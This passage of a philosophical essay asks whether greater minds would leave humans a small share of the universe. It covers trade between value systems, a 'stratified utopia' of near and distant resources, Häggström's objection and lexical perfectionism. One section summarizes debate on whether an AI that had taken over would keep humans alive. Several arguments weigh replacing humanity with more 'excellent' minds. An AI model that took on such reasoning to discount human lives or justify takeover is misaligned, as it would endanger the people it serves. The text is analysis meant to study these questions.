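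The same thing could happen with galaxies. Suppose most people have common-sense values and a smaller group wants to maximize total well-being. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the utopia it wants and let the minority have all the other galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. The minority might not need to offer much in return, because the majority would have little use for the galaxies it gave up.

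MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible if the same stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both. This is possible if the parties want different things. One group might want rocky planets at the right distance from a star, resources in our own solar system, or goods it can use soon, while another doesn't mind where its resources are or when it gets them. It is also possible if everyone is satisfied by the same use of resources, which they call a hybrid good. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values mainly wisdom could agree to create beings who are both very happy and very wise.

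It is harder to think of a hybrid that is good for both humans and greater minds, because a human body uses energy that an efficient machine could put to better use. Baum and Owe discuss letting the two live side by side, since greater minds might enjoy keeping humans as pets or historical specimens. They are sceptical, partly because such minds might enjoy an intact Earth even more, kept as a kind of wildlife preserve.

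MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that trade achieves much less between two linear views that give the distant future as much weight as the present. If each party wants as many galaxies as possible for a purpose that the other thinks worthless, every galaxy one party gains is one the other loses, and neither has anything that the other values more. A hybrid good could still help, but it is unlikely to exist if each party has a very particular idea of the best use of matter.

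People with similar views may also have less to gain from bargaining with each other than people with very different views. If Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters but disagree about which god to worship, either could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. The same might be true of perfectionists. If one wanted to fill the universe with mathematics and another with music, each would lose a lot by sharing it with the other, but either could leave humans a galaxy and lose almost nothing.

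A party's willingness to trade also depends on what it could expect to get by fighting. Tomasik imagines two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence: deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race is worth 50 to each. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this deal at 60, both do better by agreeing than by racing.

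Such agreements are most attractive to parties that value extra resources less as they gain more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units, but by agreeing to share they could have 5,000 each. The essay adds that a party that values every unit equally can profit by insuring a more cautious one. Humans might similarly give up their chance of controlling most of the universe in return for a guarantee of keeping a small part of it.

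Tomasik also describes a mind that would refuse to split the universe evenly. If the value of a brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter produces only a quarter of the value, so an even chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. A perfectionist who cares most about giant minds might reason this way. Policy C would still suit that perfectionist, because 99.99% of the matter would produce about 99.98% of the value. Fighting for the last 0.01% would make sense only if the chance of winning were better than 99.98%, even if the fight used up no resources.

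Humans may not remain so easy to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who have all the ordinary goods they want may start to want things they can never have enough of, such as twice as many years of bliss, galaxies to collect, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. A bargain made now could give people most of what they want by providing things they will soon have enough of, but the same people could be much harder to please once they are extremely rich. Trade also requires that humans have something to offer and that no one can do better by making threats or breaking the agreement.

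Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. The factions could each take a region, or they could agree on a mixture of their values and have every probe carry it. With a mixture, no faction could cheat by settling more than its share.

### Near and distant resources

The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes devoting resources near Earth to mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, and distant resources to exotic values, such as maximizing total well-being. Most people, including the author, hold both kinds of values. Mundane values concern people and places nearby, and a modest amount of resources can satisfy them. More resources can always further exotic values, but for these values it doesn't matter where or when the resources are, or whether a mind is made of neurons or something else.

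This would create a series of shells around Earth. The innermost would resemble today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. In the next few, people would live for centuries or redesign their bodies, and further out they would live in simulations. Non-human minds would come next, pursuing things we also care about, such as scientific discovery. The outermost shell might contain no minds, only matter arranged to maximize some value. One proposed candidate is "sophonium", the wisest possible substance. Perfectionists who value difficult accomplishment would probably prefer the shell of non-human scientists to the shell of sophonium.

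A worked example in the essay shows what each side gains by separating. Let x be the proportion of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and y the proportion of distant resources that does. The example measures how well the division satisfies mundane values (U_m) and exotic values (U_e) as follows:

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U_e = x + 100y

The mundane side values everything nearby at 100 and everything distant at 1, while the exotic side values them the other way round. If they share both regions equally, each side gets a total value of 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. Seizing the whole universe would give either side only 101.

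| Division | Mundane values | Exotic values | Mundane values, if they also preferred distant resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions shared equally | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets near, exotic side gets distant | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Mundane side gets distant, exotic side gets near | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Mundane side gets everything | 101 | 0 | 101 |
| Exotic side gets everything | 0 | 101 | 0 |

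In the last column, the mundane side also cares 100 times as much about distant resources as about nearby ones. Its score and the exotic side's score then always add up to 101, so neither can gain unless the other loses. The separation that was nearly ideal for both sides now leaves the mundane side with a score of 1. This is the problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe for linear views. Both formulas in the original example are also linear, but there the two sides gain from trade only because they want different regions.

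The example probably overstates what the exotic side gives up. It treats the nearby region as worth a hundredth as much to that side as everything else. If the nearby region is the Milky Way and all galaxies are equally useful, the figure should be about one in 20 billion. It is less certain that distant resources matter so little to mundane values. The author relies on introspection, reporting that the part of the mind that enjoys weekend parties would not be pleased to learn that the universe was ten times larger. But people may feel differently about a real offer of galaxies than about an abstract fact. They may also want distant resources to outrank one another, although the author suspects that status would depend more on scarce, expensive property near Earth.

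The author also considers dividing time instead of space, with mundane values having the whole universe for the first million years and exotic values afterwards. But somebody would eventually arrive to convert the humans alive at the deadline, so this arrangement, like Faggella's sugar cube, only postpones displacement.

The author thinks this division by distance is desirable but has only about a 5% chance of happening. The estimate is the product of four rough probabilities: 75% that resources go to whichever values favor them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place, 45% that they still favor different resources by then, and 30% that the arrangement lasts. Humans could still keep something without this division. If exotic values had nearly all the influence, for example, the second condition would fail, but humans might still keep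 Earth because sparing it would mean giving up very few resources.

One reader objected that some people's ideal worlds are incompatible. For instance, one person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another thinks that life in an environment managed by AI would be torture. The author replied that people who want to end the suffering in nature usually care about suffering everywhere, so most of what they want lies in distant galaxies. But the author had no good answer for someone whose only wish was to end suffering on Earth, and gave an example of a more common kind of conflict. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. Extra galaxies would not resolve this conflict, because both groups care about the same site.

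### Why one side must be cheap to satisfy

In all four proposals, one party can get nearly everything it wants from a small share of the universe, so the other gives up only that share, however much it wants. Humans are the party satisfied with the small share in all four, but the roles could be reversed. A perfectionist might want only that someone prove the deepest theorems, and see no value in anyone proving them again. If a few stars could power that work, humans could have the other galaxies.

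If humans and greater minds both hold linear views and want the same galaxies, abundance does not ease the conflict between them. Each side would consider half the universe half as good as the whole, even if the universe were a thousand times larger.

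## Is a tiny fraction of the universe a tiny loss?

People who propose setting aside a share for humans usually state the loss as a fraction. Bostrom would give up one galaxy in a hundred billion, and policy C would give up one part in ten thousand. Olle Häggström thinks this is the wrong way to measure the loss. If he is right, the size of the loss doesn't depend on how many other galaxies there are.

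### Häggström's objection

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence. Bostrom can have it fill every galaxy with hedonium, or every galaxy except the Milky Way. The two worlds differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so Häggström argues that nothing outside it can affect which choice is better. By sparing the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. On these illustrative figures, each thriving being takes the place of 10²¹ happier ones. Häggström asks whether this choice would not be far worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth.

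He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. The comparison is imperfect because the 10⁴⁵ beings would never exist, so they wouldn't be victims as a murdered person is, and the only people anyone would kill in this scenario are the humans. But a perfectionist who thinks a world is worse for lacking excellence can't give that difference much weight.

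Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and that he might be tempted by the fractions if the decision were his. He denies only that choosing the preserve means giving morality great weight. Seven years later Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, still called the preserve an "astonishing compromise" between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

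### Separability

The objection relies on a principle called separability, which Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define for populations. Let X and Y be two populations that we could bring about, and let Z be a population that will exist whatever we do. A ranking of worlds is separable if, for every X, Y and Z:

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

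In Häggström's case, X is a Milky Way full of hedonium, Y is the human preserve and Z is everything in the other galaxies. If the ranking is separable, we can ignore Z.

The simplest separable rankings are additive, meaning that each individual contributes a fixed amount and the value of the world is the sum. Total utilitarianism is additive. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare, is not even separable. Adding a person with a welfare of 5 improves a world whose average is 3 and worsens one whose average is 8, so whether the addition is an improvement depends on everyone else's welfare.

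If value is separable, abundance doesn't strengthen the case for sparing humans. If replacing humans would improve a universe with only one galaxy, it would also improve a universe with a hundred billion, and on an additive view by exactly the same amount. Asking for less than a galaxy doesn't help much either, because the quarter of a galaxy lost to a month's delay would still amount to 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ beings at Häggström's rate.

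Fractions still matter on an additive view if a fight over the Milky Way would put all the other galaxies at risk. But this is only a reason for caution, and it would not restrain a civilization that was certain to win.

### The shape of value

Not every view is separable. Let v(n) be the value of filling n galaxies with the highest excellences, scaled so that v(1) = 1. The table shows what a civilization with 10¹¹ galaxies would lose by giving up one of them. It includes two bounded views, on which total value approaches a ceiling, c.

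| Shape of value | v(n) | Value of all 10¹¹ galaxies | Loss from giving up one | Loss as a fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 10¹¹ | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Square root | √n | About 316,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Logarithmic | log₂(1 + n) | About 36.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Bounded, c = 2 | cn/(n + c − 1) | Just under 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |
| Bounded, c = 10²⁰ | cn/(n + c − 1) | Just under 10¹¹ | Just under 1 | 10⁻¹¹ |

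The fraction in the last column is tiny on every view, including the linear one, so it can't settle the dispute. The absolute loss, however, varies enormously between views. On the linear view, the last galaxy is worth as much as the first, which is Häggström's point. On the bounded view with a ceiling of 2, the first galaxy provides half of all possible value and the last adds almost nothing. A very high ceiling has no practical effect, because a hundred billion galaxies would not come close to it.

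However small the loss, a strict maximizer of excellence would still give the last galaxy to greater minds rather than to humans, because all these curves keep rising. Diminishing returns protect humans only if human flourishing also counts as a separate good.

Suppose it does, and call the value of a galaxy of human flourishing h. The preserve is better if h is greater than the loss in the table. On the linear view, h would have to exceed the value of a whole galaxy of the highest excellence. On the square-root view, it would have to exceed only 1.6 millionths of the value of the first such galaxy. If we set h at 10⁻²¹, using the ratio of Häggström's two populations as a guide, the preserve would be better only on the bounded view with a ceiling of 2.

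### Does a second library add as much as the first?

In the series *Better Futures*, which includes their essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss which of these shapes is plausible for value in general. They point out that linear views have an odd implication. If every region contributes value independently, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible universe repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. If that arrangement is a library of theorems, the best universe contains the same library in every galaxy. Anyone who thinks the second copy is worth less than the first therefore rejects separability for knowledge.

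A second library of new theorems would be worth more than a copy of the first, but perhaps less than the first itself, because a civilization would presumably work on the deepest and most fruitful questions first. If each further level of depth took ten times as much searching, a civilization with ten times as many galaxies would gain one more level, and value would grow logarithmically with resources. A perfectionist could accept this and still hold that all theorems of a given depth are equally valuable, because the returns would diminish only in how much each added galaxy helped to discover.

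The value of difficult accomplishment seems to grow closer to linearly with the number of achievers. The second person to climb a mountain alone does something as hard as the first did, and a mind that proves a theorem without knowing it has already been proved achieves just as much as the first mind to prove it. If accomplishment is good because of the difficulty overcome, a hundred billion galaxies of achievers may well be worth a hundred billion times as much as one.

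Most perfectionists value both knowledge and accomplishment, and when the two are combined, the part that grows linearly accounts for most of the loss. If 99% of the first galaxy's value came from knowledge that soon reached a ceiling and 1% from accomplishment that grew in proportion to the number of galaxies, giving up the last galaxy would still lose 0.01 units, about 6,000 times the loss on the square-root view.

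Value might also grow faster than resources, if the greatest projects need enormous scale. If it grew with the square of the number of galaxies, giving up the last galaxy would lose about 200 billion times as much value as the first one added. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject such views as "ultra-fanatical", because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

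### What the ceiling applies to

Whether a bounded view answers Häggström depends on whether the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe or only to what our civilization adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first version is more natural, but argue that it is linear in practice. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can reach, and probably contains many other civilizations. Ours could therefore make only a tiny difference to the total, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough change.

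The square-root view shows this, even though it has no ceiling. Suppose distant civilizations have already filled 10³⁰ galaxies with excellences. The first galaxy we filled would then add 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ units, and the hundred-billionth would add almost exactly the same. The ratio of the loss from giving up one galaxy to the value added by our first is therefore back to 1.

Tarsney and Thomas prove several results of this kind about welfare. For example, as the population unaffected by our choices grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank our options as an additive view would if each new person contributed their welfare minus that population's average. They argue that the unaffected population is already much larger than the present human population, partly because it includes animals that lived in the past. But those animals did not achieve excellences such as proving theorems, so the results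 apply to excellences only if a great many other minds capable of them exist or have existed.

Even then, Häggström's conclusion doesn't follow if human flourishing is a separate good. If there were already excellences elsewhere, each further galaxy of them would be worth less, but human life would be just as rare. The preserve would therefore be easier to justify than in an empty universe, unless creatures much like us were also common elsewhere.

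If the ceiling applies only to the value our own civilization adds, and is low enough for us to approach, the last galaxy is worth very little. But Moorhouse and MacAskill identify serious problems with such views. For example, these views can favour an action that makes the universe as a whole less likely to reach any given level of value.

Another problem is how to count bad things. Suppose there is a ceiling on how much good things can count in total and another for bad things, and a happy society around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling for good. Then one star system's worth of bad things gets more than halfway to the ceiling for bad, and cancels over half of the good in 10²² star systems. A galaxy of humans living roughly as we do now would probably contain far more misery than that. On this version, giving up the galaxy sacrifices almost no value, but what people did inside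 it could be disastrous.

The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. If vast amounts of good and bad then cancelled out exactly, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange too.

They conclude that most plausible views are either linear in practice or extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. But they also acknowledge a powerful objection to linear views. Suppose we could either guarantee a wonderful society confined to our solar system or take a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal universe, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly more valuable. Someone who finds that impossible to believe has a reason to doubt the linear view, and that reason doesn't depend on wanting to save humans.

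### Peaches and apples

A similar argument took place in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt had argued that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might do so because it would take less than a billionth of its resources. One commenter replied that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still at least one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than making 1% of their fruit apples. An AI that cared slightly about humans would likewise use all its resources for what it cared about more, unless it had diminishing returns or a taste for variety.

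Greenblatt answered that he was not assuming either of these. By slight caring he meant a willingness to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on something. He distinguished two ways of caring. Some people would set aside a small fraction of their wealth for a cause even if they discovered they were extremely rich. Others would give up only a fixed amount, so the fraction they spent would shrink as their wealth grew.

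A simple model shows how these spending patterns could arise. Suppose an AI has total resources W, gives humans an amount x, and places a small weight a on human survival.

| What the AI maximizes | What humans get |
|---|---|
| ax + (1 − a)(W − x) | Nothing, if a is less than one half |
| a log x + (1 − a) log(W − x) | A fixed fraction, aW |
| a log x + (W − x) | A fixed amount, a |

The first row corresponds to the peaches. The second row gives Greenblatt's constant fraction, but it does so because both goods have diminishing returns, as the commenter suspected. If a is a billionth, humans get a billionth of the resources however large W is. The third row gives humans a fixed amount, which might not be enough to protect Earth, because the delay from protecting it could mean losing part of a galaxy.

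Greenblatt doesn't need to assume diminishing returns if the AI cares about more than how matter ends up arranged. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens to take their things when leaving them alone would require giving up so little. People could refuse to kill for a galaxy even if they thought it was worth a lot.

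The commenter thought this kind of caring suits humans and "parliaments of subagents" but is a bad fit for generic AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Another reply described it as human scope insensitivity, our tendency to react similarly to very different quantities, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share because it would impair many of its other abilities. Greenblatt responded that he didn't find it obvious that advanced minds would care only about the final arrangement of matter, and do so roughly linearly.

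Another commenter argued that an AI might care as much about an enormous number of other things as it does about us, and giving a billionth of its resources to each of a billion causes would use them all up. Humans would keep their share only if the AI had some reason to put them ahead of most of the other things it might care slightly about.

### Sparing humans on a linear view

Someone who holds a linear view might still spare humans because they are unsure it is right. Suppose that, on a rival view, a galaxy of human flourishing achieves half of all possible value. If we put extinction at 0 and the best possible future at 1 on both views, keeping the preserve loses 10⁻¹¹ on the linear view and gains 0.5 on the rival. The preserve is then worth keeping if the rival view has more than about a one-in-50-billion chance of being right.

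This result depends on how we compare the two views. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we can affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who compared views in this way would then have had to give linear views less than a billionth of their earlier weight in the same decisions, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. The methods they find more plausible give unbounded views more influence. If both views instead assigned the same value to the first galaxy of excellences, and the rival valued the human galaxy equally, the rival would need to be more likely than not.

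Anyone who defends the preserve by appealing to uncertainty also concedes that, if the linear view is true, sparing humans is as great a loss as Häggström thinks. The preserve is then only insurance against being wrong, and we would need it less as we became more certain. That weakens the argument in Bostrom's original scenario, where the superintelligence has already worked out what is right.

*Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015) reprinted Häggström's objection for an online reading group. One commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that some uncertainty might remain even after an AI had thought for a long time. He or she added that the universe could be infinite, in which case a finite amount of good might make no difference to the total. Another reader, LawrenceC, asked whether any finite action would then matter, and diegocaleiro accepted that none would if value simply adds up. But this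 would remove the moral reason to give humans a galaxy as well as the moral reason to take it from them.

Another reason to share is fairness. richard_ngo (2019) asked utilitarians in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* whether they would accept replacing everyone with happier beings. Carl Shulman, who is not a utilitarian, sided with Bostrom and wrote that refusing to leave existing beings one galaxy out of billions would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident". He relied mainly on contractarianism, the view that moral rules are terms that people with different aims could agree to. He added that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to leaving others alone, because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict.

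Simon Knutsson, whose paper had prompted the question, asked about a dictator so powerful that other people's wishes made no practical difference. Such a dictator would not need to bargain and might never have made a commitment. Shulman replied that the dictator might still be in a simulation or might one day meet aliens, but granted that Knutsson could rule out both possibilities by stipulation. The dictator would then commit atrocities, which Shulman took as a reason for everyone else to keep such people from gaining power. Knutsson thought it a weakness that the case against killing everyone depended on such speculative considerations.

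A linear perfectionist who accepts fair division concedes that we should not always bring about the best outcome. Fairness also doesn't explain why the human share should be tiny. If each outlook has an equal claim, humans might be entitled to half the universe, or to half the Milky Way if it were the only galaxy. Abundance makes it easier for humans to accept less than they could fairly demand.

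The remaining reply, Bostrom's own, is that people can give morality great weight without always obeying it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen describes a related idea, the agent-centred prerogative, which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended. It allows people to give their own interests more weight than those interests have from an impartial view, so they need not produce the best outcome if doing so requires too great a personal sacrifice. richard_ngo similarly counts people as utilitarians if their moral preferences are utilitarian, even if they often act on personal preferences.

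Whether this answers Häggström depends on what giving morality great weight means. Bostrom gives it great weight if that means devoting nearly all available resources to what morality favours, because he gives up all but one galaxy. But if weight is the rate at which someone trades their own interests against other people's, he gives morality little, since on Häggström's figures he counts each being in the preserve as much as at least 10²¹ others. The share of galaxies given up also exaggerates the sacrifice, because most people would have had little use for those galaxies.

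This reply concedes that the preserve is the worse outcome, and it excuses only those who would have to sacrifice something for the better one. Greater minds would lose nothing by taking the Milky Way, so a prerogative would give them no reason to leave it alone. They would need some other reason, such as a rule against killing, and that rule would protect humans just as well in a universe with a single galaxy.

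## Does abundance help if excellence outranks every human good absolutely?

A perfectionist who also values human flourishing can accept a small enough loss of excellence in exchange for more flourishing. Other perfectionists hold that excellence is lexically superior to human good, which means that even the smallest gain in excellence outweighs any loss of human good. The term "lexical", which John Rawls shortened from "lexicographical" in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

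Derek Parfit suggested a view of this kind in 1986 and called it perfectionism. Nebel (2022) summarizes it in *Totalism without Repugnance* as the view that any loss of the best things in life makes the world worse, whatever else we gain. Parfit was comparing Mozart with muzak, but if machines could produce far more of the best things than we can, his view would seem to leave no room for us.

### Strong and weak superiority

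Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two ways in which a good A can outrank a good B:

- A is strongly superior to B if one unit of A is better than any number of units of B.
- A is weakly superior to B if some number of units of A is better than any number of units of B.

They also apply the idea to attributes of an outcome. One attribute is superior to another if any improvement in it is better than any change in the other. Excellence would be lexically superior to human good in this sense.

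Most things people choose between do not outrank each other absolutely. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen will usually switch if offered enough extra days in Copenhagen.

The distinction goes back to the philosopher James Griffin, who called the strong relation "trumping" and the weak one "discontinuity". He found it plausible that fifty years of life with love, beauty and accomplishment outrank any number of years in which simple pleasure only slightly exceeds pain. That is weak superiority, because it doesn't imply that one day of the better life would also outrank any number of those years.

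### The pair argument

Write each possible future as a pair (E, H), where E is the amount of excellence and H the amount of human good. Let E = 1 be the most excellence the reachable universe could produce, and H = 1 be full human flourishing. Nebel ranks pairs of important and trivial goods by the standard lexical rule, which here says:

(E₁, H₁) is better than (E₂, H₂) if E₁ > E₂, or if E₁ = E₂ and H₁ > H₂.

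Under this rule, a future without humans, (1, 0), is better than one in which humans flourish at a small loss of excellence, (1 − e, 1), whenever e is greater than zero. The future without humans has more excellence, and human goods matter only when excellence is equal.

A slight trade-off is thus no better for humans than a severe one. Under this rule, it would be wrong to spare humanity whether that meant losing half of all possible excellence or only 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of it, which is Earth's sunlight as a share of the starlight in the reachable universe. Diminishing returns don't help either, because the last galaxy still adds some excellence.

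Human good does count for something on this view, because (1, 1) is better than (1, 0). A lexical perfectionist would prefer to keep humans if doing so lost no excellence. Rawls points out that a principle lower in a lexical order never applies unless the ones above it set definite requirements that can be fully met. He could put equal liberty first because a society can satisfy it and then turn to the next principle. If he had put maximizing utility first, the later principles would never have applied. Whether abundance can help humans therefore depends on whether the requirement of excellence can ever be fully met without the resources they use.

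### Could the loss be exactly zero?

Abundance could help if excellence has a ceiling that greater minds actually reach. If they only got close, each further galaxy would still add a little excellence. But suppose there are finitely many deep theorems and the highest good is to know them all. Once someone has proved the last one, more galaxies add nothing to that good, so humans can have them. An all-or-nothing good would work the same way. Nebel suggests, for example, that we might care most about whether people are sufficiently autonomous, and not about further degrees of autonomy.

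A ceiling is more plausible for knowledge than for difficult accomplishment, because the billionth accomplishment might be worth as much as the first. Greater minds would also have to be certain that they could reach the ceiling without Earth's resources.

Perhaps only the single greatest achievement counts. If the greatest possible work takes ten galaxies, and everyone knows how to produce it, the remaining 20 billion or so are free for other uses. But greater minds would probably have to search for it. Suppose they make one independent attempt in each of 20 billion galaxies, all equally likely to produce the best result. The attempt in the Milky Way then has a one-in-20-billion chance of being the best, so giving the galaxy to humans slightly lowers the expected quality of the best result.

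Humans might instead live on resources that greater minds can't use, but there are few of these. Anywhere warm enough for people is far warmer than empty space, and a machine can get useful work out of the difference. Greater minds could also take Earth apart, since overcoming its gravity would take only about a week of the Sun's energy output. They could even use what their large projects left over. If every project needed exactly three galaxies, for example, 20 billion galaxies would leave two, which greater minds could use to check proofs or store copies. If excellence has absolute priority, even the tiny gain from those uses would outrank any human good.

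If the universe contains infinitely many civilizations, the total amount of excellence (E) may be infinite whatever we do, and losing a galaxy's worth would not change it. Our options would then tie on E, and human good (H) would decide between them. But such a universe would probably also contain infinitely many creatures like us, so our options would tie on H as well. A perfectionist can avoid these ties by holding that a world gets worse whenever it loses excellence in one place and gains none anywhere else. On that view, giving a galaxy to humans again counts as a loss.

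Arrhenius and Rabinowicz similarly object that if each unit of a higher good were infinitely valuable, two units would not obviously be better than one. The pair rule avoids this problem because it measures excellence in finite amounts and compares those amounts before anything else.

The most promising possibility is that humans contribute their own kinds of excellence. A climber with a human body, or a poet who writes about death because she will die, may achieve something that no immortal machine could. If each kind of excellence counts separately, and more of the same kind adds less and less, a galaxy of human achievement could add more than the 20-billionth galaxy of machine achievement. Sparing humans would then increase total excellence. Abundance would help here, because the more galaxies greater minds already had, the less they would lose by having one fewer.

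But this depends on human achievements being different in kind. If all excellence lies on one scale and additional excellence doesn't lose value, greater minds would achieve more with the same resources, and human achievements couldn't make up for what humans used. Greater minds might also need only a few thousand humans, or be able to create new ones whenever they wanted human poetry. Either would preserve human excellence without protecting the people now alive.

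### When only enough excellence outranks humanity

Human good has a better chance of getting some of the resources if excellence is only weakly superior. Suppose human good can be worth at most 1,000 units in total, however much there is, and each galaxy of excellence is worth one unit. Then 1,001 galaxies of excellence outrank any amount of human good, but enough human good can outweigh a single galaxy. Giving humans one galaxy therefore loses one unit and could gain hundreds, while giving them a billion galaxies loses a billion units and gains at most 1,000.

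The point where sharing stops being worthwhile depends on how human good grows with g, the number of galaxies humans have. For the table, we assume that human good is worth 1,000g/(g + 1) units.

| Galaxies for humans | Human good gained | Excellence lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | +499 |
| 31 | 969 | 31 | +938 |
| 999 | 999 | 999 | 0 |
| 2 million | Just under 1,000 | 2 million | About −2 million |
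| 1 billion | Just under 1,000 | 1 billion | About −1 billion |

The best share for humans is 31 galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom's policy C would give them about two million, which is far too many. Preserving Earth is probably worthwhile. At Greenblatt's upper limit, it would take a billionth of the reachable universe, equivalent to 20 galaxies, so human life on Earth would have to be worth more than 20 of the possible 1,000 units to justify this.

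The result in this example depends on the number of galaxies given up, not the fraction. Giving humans one galaxy would be an improvement even if it were the only one. The ceiling of 1,000 units, rather than abundance, protects humans. If everything humans could ever achieve were worth less than one galaxy of excellence, as Häggström's illustrative figures imply, giving them a galaxy would never be worthwhile.

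Such a ceiling is hard to avoid. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen that if one good is weakly superior to another, and ordinary numbers can represent the ranking, the total value of the lower good must have an upper limit. Each further group of humans would eventually add almost no value. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith objects to modelling lexical priority with such a limit because it values different people's well-being differently.

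Griffin wanted weak superiority without this consequence. He thought that lower goods could keep their full value as they piled up and still never add up to the higher one. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, strengthens an earlier proof by Jensen that this can't work. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Any two outcomes can be compared.
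2. If one outcome matches or beats a second, and the second matches or beats a third, the first also matches or beats the third.
3. Replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

Suppose that some number of human planets, k, is at least as good as one galaxy of excellence. Then 2k planets are at least as good as two galaxies, because replacing each galaxy in turn with k planets doesn't make things worse. The same reasoning applies to any number of galaxies, so enough human planets can always match them, and excellence isn't even weakly superior.

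Anyone who accepts these assumptions must also accept either that one unit of excellence outranks all human good or that enough human good can make up for any loss of excellence. This choice doesn't arise in the 1,000-unit example because (3) is false there: the value a human galaxy adds depends on how many others there are.

Nebel rejects (1) instead. On his proposal, a large enough advantage in the higher good makes an outcome better whatever happens to the lower one. If the advantage is smaller and the loss of the lower good is large, neither outcome is better, but they are not equally good. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 galaxies. If only the goodness of outcomes mattered, it would then be permissible to give humans one galaxy, but also permissible to refuse, however many humans died as a result. Nebel has since come to doubt that outcomes can be incomparable in this way.

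### Small steps

Imagine a line of minds from the greatest possible mind to an ordinary human, each very slightly less capable than the one before. Suppose that the greatest mind's achievements are strongly superior to the human's. On the three assumptions above, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that some mind's achievements must be strongly superior to those of the next mind in line. It would then be right to give up a whole civilization of the lesser minds for one more achievement by minds almost exactly like them.

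A perfectionist could instead draw the line between excellences and comforts, rather than between kinds of mind. But people prove theorems and write symphonies, so much of what humans do would then be above the line and count towards E, even if machines could produce more of it.

One reply is that small differences can add up to strong superiority if goods lose value as they accumulate. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further unit of a good adds half as much as the one before, so the totals stay below 10, 6 and 4. The best good is strongly superior to the worst, because one unit of it is worth 5 and any number of units of the worst are worth less than 4. But no good is strongly superior to the next one down, because enough units of the middle good are better than one unit of the best, and enough of the worst are better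 than one of the middle.

They prove that weak superiority must still occur somewhere in the sequence, but argue that it needn't involve a large difference in value. They think such rankings may be unproblematic if welfare includes perfectionist goods. But the example gives up assumption (3), which the pair rule satisfies, so it does not rescue that rule.

Nebel compares the objection to the puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. There may likewise be no clear point at which lives stop being excellent, even though some are excellent and others are not. Ordinary morality already gives great weight to vague distinctions, such as whether someone's consent was informed. This makes lexical rankings seem less absurd, but a vague boundary is still a poor basis for deciding whose interests should come first, because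 minds just on either side of it would be almost identical.

### Tiny chances

Risk is a bigger problem in practice. Smith describes a way to extend a lexical ranking to uncertain outcomes, which is to compare the expected amount of the higher good under each option and consider the lower good only if those amounts are equal. Suppose that avoiding a death has lexical priority over avoiding headaches, and that driving to the pharmacy has a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone. It would then be wrong to make the trip for painkillers, however many headaches they would cure. A lexical perfectionist would treat humanity's survival like the headaches, considering it only when the options have equal expected excellence.

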